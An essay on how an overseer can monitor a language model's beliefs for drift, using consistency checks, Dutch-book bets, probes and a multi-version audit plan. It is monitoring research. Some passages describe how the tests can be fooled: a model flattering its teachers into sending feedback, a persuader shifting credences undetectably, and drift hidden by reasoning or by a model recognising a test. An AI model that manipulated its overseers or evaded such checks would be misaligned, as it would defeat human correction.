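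Games with known odds allow a more exact comparison. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models, including Llama 3.1 70B, play repeatedly against an opponent of one of two types. If, for example, one type plays move A 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, each A should double the odds on the first type, whether it comes in round 2 or round 12. Sobotka and colleagues compared the correct change in log-odds with the changes in the model's stated belief and in an internal belief read from its activations with a probe.

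In the early rounds, the internal changes correlated with the correct changes much better than the stated changes did. Both correlations then fell, the internal one to less than half its initial value by round 10. In two more complicated games, a version of poker and a word game with a hidden impostor, it fell that far by the third turn. The changes also shrank. Llama's internal belief moved by about the right amount at first, but by too little later. Imran and colleagues found a similar under-reaction to written evidence.

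The order of the opponent's moves also mattered, though it shouldn't when the moves are independent. The first and most recent moves were the easiest to recover from Llama's activations, and the middle ones were the hardest.

The model may not act on the information such a probe extracts. In games where the model didn't know the opponent's strategy, choosing the best reply to the model's internal belief would have earned more than the model's own play about 95 per cent of the time. Pushing the activations towards a different belief about the opponent brought the model's moves closer to the moves appropriate to that belief in only about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

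The under-reaction might grow because the activations encode the proportion of rounds in which the opponent has played A, which changes less with each new move. One move can shift this proportion by a half in round 2 but by at most a tenth in round 10, while the correct change in log-odds stays the same size. The model's guess about the opponent could then become more accurate each round even as its individual updates looked less Bayesian.

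## What each account lets an overseer predict and test

An overseer, meaning anyone responsible for checking a model, can't ask it about everything after every update, so she needs to know which answers to check and what a change in one answer implies for the others. The accounts help with this in different ways.

| Account | Prediction | What she has to measure | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
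| Jeffrey conditioning | The new credences in a few pivotal propositions determine the rest | The pivotal credences, and other credences conditional on them | Changes in the conditional credences |
| Virtual evidence | An input adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever the model starts | The effect of each input, alone and in combination | Whether the input deserved that much weight |
| Radical probabilism | By the model's own lights, its expected drift is zero | Credences before and after, on many questions | A model that ignores evidence |
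| Logical induction | No efficient betting strategy wins without limit | Credences in many linked claims, over a long time | Any pattern she doesn't think to bet on |

### Jeffrey conditioning: a few credences to watch

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.10 that a bridge is closed. The overseer also measures what it expects if the bridge is closed and if it is open. After an update, she asks only about the bridge and gets 0.60. If rigidity holds, she can calculate the other new credences without asking:

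| | If closed | If open | Before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buses run late | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| The ferry is full | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| The bakery sells out | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Suppose the update also taught the model that buses have a good diversion, so its credence in late buses given a closure fell from 0.90 to 0.50. Its new credence in late buses is then 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.38, and the overseer's prediction is 0.24 too high. This error equals the model's new credence in the closure multiplied by the drop in the conditional credence, 0.60 × 0.40.

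The same multiplication shows how a change can stay hidden. If the model's credence in a closure had been 0.01, learning about the diversion would have moved its answer about the buses by only 0.004, and the overseer would probably have noticed nothing until the model became convinced that the bridge was closed. Two changes can also cancel each other out. If late buses became less likely given a closure (0.80) and more likely given an open bridge (0.35), the answer would still be 0.62.

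She therefore has to recheck some of the conditional credences after each update. For a thousand consequences of the closure, she would measure two thousand conditional credences at the start, then ask about the bridge and a random sample of the conditional credences each time. If 5 per cent of them have moved, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that moved. This method saves fewer questions as she adds pivotal propositions, because ten yes-or-no propositions can have 1,024 combinations of answers.

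After fine-tuning, I would trust the sample more than the pivots. When Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on one false fact, the model got worse at telling real things from invented ones, and no calculation from its credence in that fact would have predicted this.

### Virtual evidence: adding up small pushes

Suppose a long conversation contains twenty messages that each favour some claim by 1.2 to 1. A model that starts with a credence of 0.10 in the claim moves by less than two percentage points after the first message, and no message moves it by as much as five. An alarm set to go off at a five-point change would never go off. But each message adds 0.18 to the log-odds, so together they add 3.65, a likelihood ratio of about 38 to 1, and raise the model's credence to 0.81.

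Virtual evidence gives the overseer a testable prediction only when she measures an input's strength in one case and uses it to predict the change in another. If these twenty messages have a fixed strength, they should raise the credence of a copy of the model from 0.50 to 0.97. Adding up the changes she has already observed doesn't test the account, because they must sum to the total change under any account of belief revision.

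The overseer can also test inputs in combination. Suppose a model's credence in a claim starts at 0.20. A document alone doubles the odds, raising the credence to 0.33, and a conversation alone triples them, raising it to 0.43. Together they should multiply the odds by six and raise the credence to 0.60. If it only reaches 0.43, the document added nothing to the conversation, perhaps because both repeated the same news story. In that case the overseer was wrong to expect 0.60, since the model was right not to count the story twice.

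A fixed strength is a poor assumption for training, because a gradient step on the same example changes the odds less when the model already gives the trained answer a high credence. An overseer who measured the example's strength when the model's credence was 0.50 would overestimate its effect at a credence of 0.90.

Log-odds also magnify measurement errors near certainty. Misreading 0.98 as 0.99 roughly doubles the odds, whereas misreading 0.50 as 0.51 multiplies them by only 1.04. The total log-odds also don't distinguish repetition from independent evidence, so the overseer needs a record of where the inputs came from and how strong they were.

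### Radical probabilism: whose expectation counts

The expectation in the martingale property is the model's own. An overseer who knows more can have a different one.

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.5 in each of 100 claims and is about to receive a test result for each. The tests are right 80 per cent of the time. According to the model's own credences, each one is equally likely to move to 0.8 or 0.2, so the expected change is zero. But the overseer picked claims that she knows are true. She expects about 80 of the credences to rise to 0.8 and 20 to fall to 0.2, for an average of 0.68, so she can predict an average rise of 0.18 even if the model is perfectly rational.

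A set of old forecasting questions creates the same problem if she chose them with the outcomes in mind. She should pick questions without looking at the answers, and predict changes only from information that the model had. The regression that He and colleagues use comes close to this, because it uses the starting credence to predict the change. Even so, a model might lack the information that its credences of 0.7 usually rise, since that pattern appears only across many questions.

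A more direct test would be to ask the model, before it reads a file, to forecast its credence after reading it. If the forecast differs on average from its present credence, the two answers conflict whatever the file contains. The model could easily pass, though, by repeating its present credence as the forecast.

A model that never updates also passes the test, because a credence that stays at 0.7 through every document and proof has an expected change of zero. The overseer therefore has to pair the test with evidence that should change the model's credence by a known amount, such as a hint from a source with a stated accuracy.

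#### How noise imitates a correction

Errors in the first measurement can make a model seem to correct itself when nothing has changed. Suppose its credences are fixed but vary between questions, with a variance of 0.04. The overseer measures each one twice, with independent errors that have a variance of 0.01. If b is the true credence and e₁ and e₂ are the errors, she records b + e₁ and then b + e₂. The recorded change is e₂ − e₁. Its covariance with the first reading is −0.01, because e₁ appears in both with opposite signs. The variance of the first reading is 0.04 + 0.01, so the slope of her regression is

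−0.01 / 0.05 = −0.2

A reading that was too high by chance will usually be lower next time. The overseer would conclude that high credences tend to fall and low ones to rise, even though no credence had changed.

If the true slope is M, the same noise makes the measured slope 0.8M − 0.2, so a model that strongly entrenches its beliefs, with M = 0.25, would appear to have a slope of zero. Independent errors therefore can't explain the mostly positive slopes that He and colleagues found, and may have hidden part of the effect. By contrast, if a judge model makes the same error on a question both times, that error cancels out when the change is calculated.

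The overseer can correct for this by measuring the starting credence twice, with different wording. She uses one reading as the predictor and subtracts the other from the later credence to get the change. The errors in the two readings are then independent, so fixed credences give an average slope of zero. A real slope will still look too small, at 0.8 times its true size in this example, but she can estimate that factor from how closely the two starting readings agree.

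### Logical induction: the overseer as a trader

No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor over unlimited time. An overseer has limited time, but she can place the bets that seem most likely to win. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) automated this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They generated groups of logically linked questions about future events, asked a model each question separately, and calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee whatever happened.

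Their bettor trades in a market whose prices follow a logarithmic rule. If a model gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, the bettor's guaranteed profit is about one cent per dollar of market subsidy. They count a guaranteed profit of that size or larger as a failure. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.90, which is also 0.10 away from 1, but the guaranteed profit is nearly six cents because the rule penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

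The table gives results for five of their ten checks. The failure rates are for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. The correlations show how closely larger violations went with less accurate forecasts across several forecasting systems. In each pair, the first figure is for questions from prediction sites and the second is for questions written from news articles.

| Check | Requirement | Failures by o1-mini | Correlation with forecast error |
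|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same credence in both wordings | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by P(B) and P(not B) | 47% / 45% | 0.20 / −0.11 |

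The conditional check was the best predictor of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested a limited selection of forecasters, and that part of the correlation may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The last row is also relevant to the bridge example, because Jeffrey's rule predicts a credence by averaging conditional ones, and o1-mini's answers failed to average correctly almost half the time before anyone had updated it.

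#### Later results

Newer models vary widely in how coherent their probabilities are. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about a stock's return on the next trading day. Each model gave probabilities for 14 overlapping events, each in a separate chat. One model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to the return being in either range, although the first two add up to 0.7833. Suppose a share in each event pays $1 if the event happens and is priced at the model's probability. A bettor who buys a third of a share in each of the first two events and sells a third of a share in the combined one makes 1.1 cents, whatever the stock does.

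They measured the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. This is also the size of the correction needed, since a profit of 0.02 means that changing each answer by at most 0.02 can make them all coherent. The average was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS, an open model from August 2025, had the lowest figure in a group that included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Stakes have to be limited because, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* points out, a bettor who can multiply every stake can turn any incoherence into as large a profit as she likes. Without a limit, the test can show only whether the answers are coherent, not how incoherent they are.

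Irrelevant remarks from the user could increase GPT-OSS's incoherence tenfold, and one of the worst was a remark that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%". Asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence, so an overseer who checks a model that way could miss incoherence that affects people who ask one question at a time.

A model can be incoherent across prompts even if it predicts its training text perfectly. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves this with two authors who write in different styles, one who affirms a claim and one who denies it. Suppose the author is the believer with probability 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after a casual one. An ideal predictor of the text then gives the claim those same probabilities. A bettor can sell a $1 bet on the claim at the first price and buy it back at the second, making 60 cents whether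 or not the claim is true. Dragonevskiy grants that style is evidence about the author. But a user's choice of style is no evidence about the claim, so a model that answers users shouldn't let it change the probability it gives the claim.

#### Why a pass means little

A model can pass many checks without having any information about the questions. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 0.5 to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. Andrews and Sarkar give the opposite example of a perfectly coherent forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 per cent.

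The second kind of failure occurs in practice. Dragonevskiy tested four small models and found almost no incoherence in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model when it answered in a single format. But the model was close to certain about nearly everything, including invented facts it should have been unsure about. A bettor who compared its answers to a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false one could still make a guaranteed profit that averaged 0.064 and exceeded 0.25 on 13 per cent of propositions.

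Adding questions can also turn a pass into a failure. The incoherence that Andrews and Sarkar measure can only rise or stay the same as they add events, so the amount found with any finite set of questions is a lower bound. Dragonevskiy points out that testing a large set of logically linked credences for full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in general. An overseer can efficiently check every pair or triple of claims, but may miss violations that involve more claims at once.

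Correcting a model's answers on some consistency checks doesn't reliably fix the others. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model several linked questions and adjusts the answers to remove the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from their inconsistency. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its forecasts reliably improved. For example, if a model answers three successive rewordings of a question with 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, averaging each answer with the next gives 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree.

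Training may do better. Dragonevskiy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to reduce a simulated trader's profits. In the first attempt, half the runs became coherent but less accurate, in some cases because they moved every credence to 0.5. Adding a penalty for inaccurate answers mostly prevented this. The median profit from bets on a claim and its negation fell to 0.0015, compared with 0.282 after ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy on facts didn't drop. The accuracy penalty alone produced part of the fall in profit. With a 7-billion-parameter model, one of the four runs again became coherent but less accurate.

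All these bets compare credences held at the same time. To test for drift, an overseer would have to trade across time. She could record a model's credences before and after a long session, look for a profitable rule on half of the questions, and try it on the other half, trading at most one share per question. The rule might be "buy whenever the credence is above 0.7, and sell after the session". If it earned an average of 3 cents per question on 500 new questions, with a standard deviation of 20 cents, the profit would be more than three times its standard error. She needs to test on new questions because someone who tries a hundred useless rules will usually find a few that worked by luck.

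### Virtual evidence as feedback

An overseer may want to correct a model as well as measure it. Demski suggests that if a system accepts virtual evidence, its teachers could give it likelihood ratios about anything, including abstract matters such as how to think about a problem. Usually a teacher can only supply observations and hope the system draws the right lesson. With virtual evidence, she could tell it directly that a style of argument is three times as likely to appear in a bad proof as in a good one, or that the odds on some principle should double. Demski thinks this may matter for AI safety.

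Demski presents the idea in a dialogue between Jeffrey and a sceptic who defends conditioning. The sceptic prefers a system with a clear boundary, where definite signals arrive and the system reasons explicitly about what they mean. He objects that a ratio supplied from outside is already interpreted, with no model behind the interpretation. But he can't offer a fully Bayesian treatment of logical uncertainty, and he concedes that virtual evidence about arbitrary propositions looks like a useful way to train a system. He still suspects there is a Bayesian way to do everything one might want.

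His preference for treating a message as an event has a practical advantage, because it lets the system account for how reliable the teacher is. Suppose a teacher sends a ratio of 4:1 in favour of a principle to which the system gives 0.5. If the system applies the ratio literally, it moves to 0.8. Suppose instead that it treats the message as an event, and that the teacher sends such messages in 30 per cent of cases where the principle is true and 20 per cent of cases where it is false. The message then supports the principle by only 1.5:1, and the system moves to 0.6. If the system has flattered the teacher into sending the message, she would have sent it whether or not the principle was true, so the ratio is 1:1 and the system stays at 0.5.

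A system that applies every ratio literally is easier to correct but also easier for an intruder to corrupt, and it may gain by influencing its teachers. A system that interprets the ratios can discount bad ones but also explain away good ones. Current training with rewards is closer to the literal version, because under the ideal formula that Korbak and colleagues derived, the reward multiplies the odds of one text over another by a fixed ratio, whatever the rater's reasons.

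The tests above don't distinguish deliberation that a model should trust from manipulation. A persuader could move a model's credence from 0.6 to 0.9 on a randomly chosen half of a set of questions and to 0.3 on the other half. The average would stay at 0.6, so the martingale property would hold. The persuader could also adjust every linked credence to match, so that no set of bets placed on a single day would guarantee a profit against the model.

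An overseer can expose this trick by checking claims with known answers, because about 60 per cent of them would turn out to be true whether their credence was 0.9 or 0.3. This check won't help with a question that has no agreed answer, or with a persuader who is honest about everything except one important claim. A logical inductor has the same problem. It comes to trust its own future prices as the algorithm defines them, but that trust doesn't extend to whatever its computer outputs after a fault or an intrusion. To tell legitimate influences from the rest, an overseer needs to know how a change came about, which can't be determined from the credences alone.

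### An audit across versions and sessions

An overseer could combine these tests in an audit like this:

1. Write about 200 families of questions. Each has a claim, its negation, a consequence of the claim, the same consequence conditional on the claim and on its negation, and an unrelated claim. Prepare several paraphrases of every question, and include some claims with known answers.
2. Put the full set to the same version twice on the same day, in separate chats. The difference between the two runs shows how much noise to expect.
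3. Record both the stated probability and the probabilities of "yes" and "no", with reasoning on and off. Add internal readings if the weights are available.
4. Repeat this for each new version, and before and after long sessions. During a session, ask the questions in a copy of the conversation so that they don't influence the original.
5. Include sessions and training runs where the right amount of change is known, with some where it is zero.
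6. Keep every individual answer.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, has tried much of this on two small open models, though he measured behaviour instead of credences. He wrote 30 questions for each of two dispositions, self-interest and acceptance of being stopped or modified, and worded each question in six ways. He also used 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without paraphrases. As expected, two samples from the same model showed no difference. He then fine-tuned the models on medical advice, varying the proportion that was subtly harmful. His method could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points.

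Reasoning hid most of the drift in Kaplan's Qwen model. With reasoning on, the model trained on data that was three quarters harmful behaved indistinguishably from the model trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, its behaviour and the readings from its activations shifted steadily as the harmful proportion grew. An overseer who tested the model only with reasoning on, the default setting, would have passed a model that might behave differently once someone turned reasoning off to save money.

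Kaplan also found that a single average over all his questions would have missed the drift, which was concentrated in a few dispositions. The same could happen with credences. If the changes across 200 families have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the average change is 0.007. A shift of 0.30 in five of the families would move the average by only 0.0075, about one standard error, which looks like noise. The overseer should therefore examine topics separately and choose them before she sees the results.

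#### Versions and dates

Differences between model versions can be much larger than the effects of prompt wording. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 judged the same research papers. Changing the prompt moved any one model's acceptance rate by at most 25 points, but the gap between the two versions stayed between 43 and 79 points.

A model can also change under the same name, or become unavailable. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a plan to repeat a fairness audit by sending identical prompts to the same dated release of GPT-4.1. Only one of the four models in the first round was still available under its old name. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports answers to the same questions, asked twice a day for 30 days to measure noise. For every model, answers from consecutive days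 differed more than answers from the same day, and a minority of questions accounted for a disproportionate share of the drift. But the chatbots could search the web and the study took place in the weeks before an election, so some changes may have been reasonable responses to news.

Saving individual answers takes few resources, and a comparison can be useless without them. *The Moving Target* (2026) tracks benchmark scores on fixed sets of 200 questions across several generations of open models, but the individual answers behind its figures weren't kept. If 20 answers go from right to wrong and 20 others go from wrong to right, the score stays the same, and nobody can tell afterwards that 40 answers changed.

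#### Measures that disagree

The overseer shouldn't average her stated and internal measures of a model's confidence, because they can respond to different things. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, applied four measures to the same conversations. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy stayed the same. The probability the model assigned to the answer's text often rose on the same turns. The model's judgment of whether its own answer was true barely changed unless the user proposed a wrong answer.

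Tran also trained a probe on the model's first answers and then kept it fixed. Its output rose when the model switched to the right answer, but also when the model kept a wrong one, so it was tracking persistence more than truth. That pattern didn't appear on new questions in four of the other models, so an overseer would have to validate a probe separately for each model and recheck it during long conversations. Probes can still be useful. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), they recovered better-calibrated confidence than the forecasting model stated.

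Repeating a prompt word for word is a weak test of a measure's reliability. GPT-OSS gave the same answer in all five of Andrews and Sarkar's runs for 95 per cent of questions, but was still incoherent. Xu and colleagues found that answers a model gave 30 times out of 30 often changed when the prompt included misleading text. The paraphrases and linked claims test for these failures.

#### What researchers have tried

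| Part of the audit | Closest trial so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions to successive versions | *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*; *The Moving Target* | They compare ratings and scores, not credences |
| Repeats over time with a noise baseline | *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* | A way to separate drift from news |
| Paraphrases, same-model comparison, known amounts of training | Kaplan | Credences, and larger models |
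| Linked propositions | Paleka and colleagues; Andrews and Sarkar | The same links before and after an update |
| Stated and internal measures together | Tran; Kaplan | Long sessions |
| Long sessions | Geng and colleagues | Evidence of known strength |
| Conditional credences before and after an update | Apparently untried as a full test | A direct test of rigidity |
| The model's forecasts of its own later credences | Apparently untried | A test of drift by the model's own lights |
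| A trading rule tested on new questions | The regression by He and colleagues is the closest | Trades on questions not used to find the rule |

Most of the parts therefore exist, but in separate studies that used different models and measures. A first version could use one open model, so that the weights stay available, and focus on the two untried parts and the trading rule.

It would still depend on the model treating test questions like ordinary ones. Kaplan found that the questions that looked most like tests didn't show less drift than the others, but he couldn't rule out that the model behaved differently because it recognised a test.
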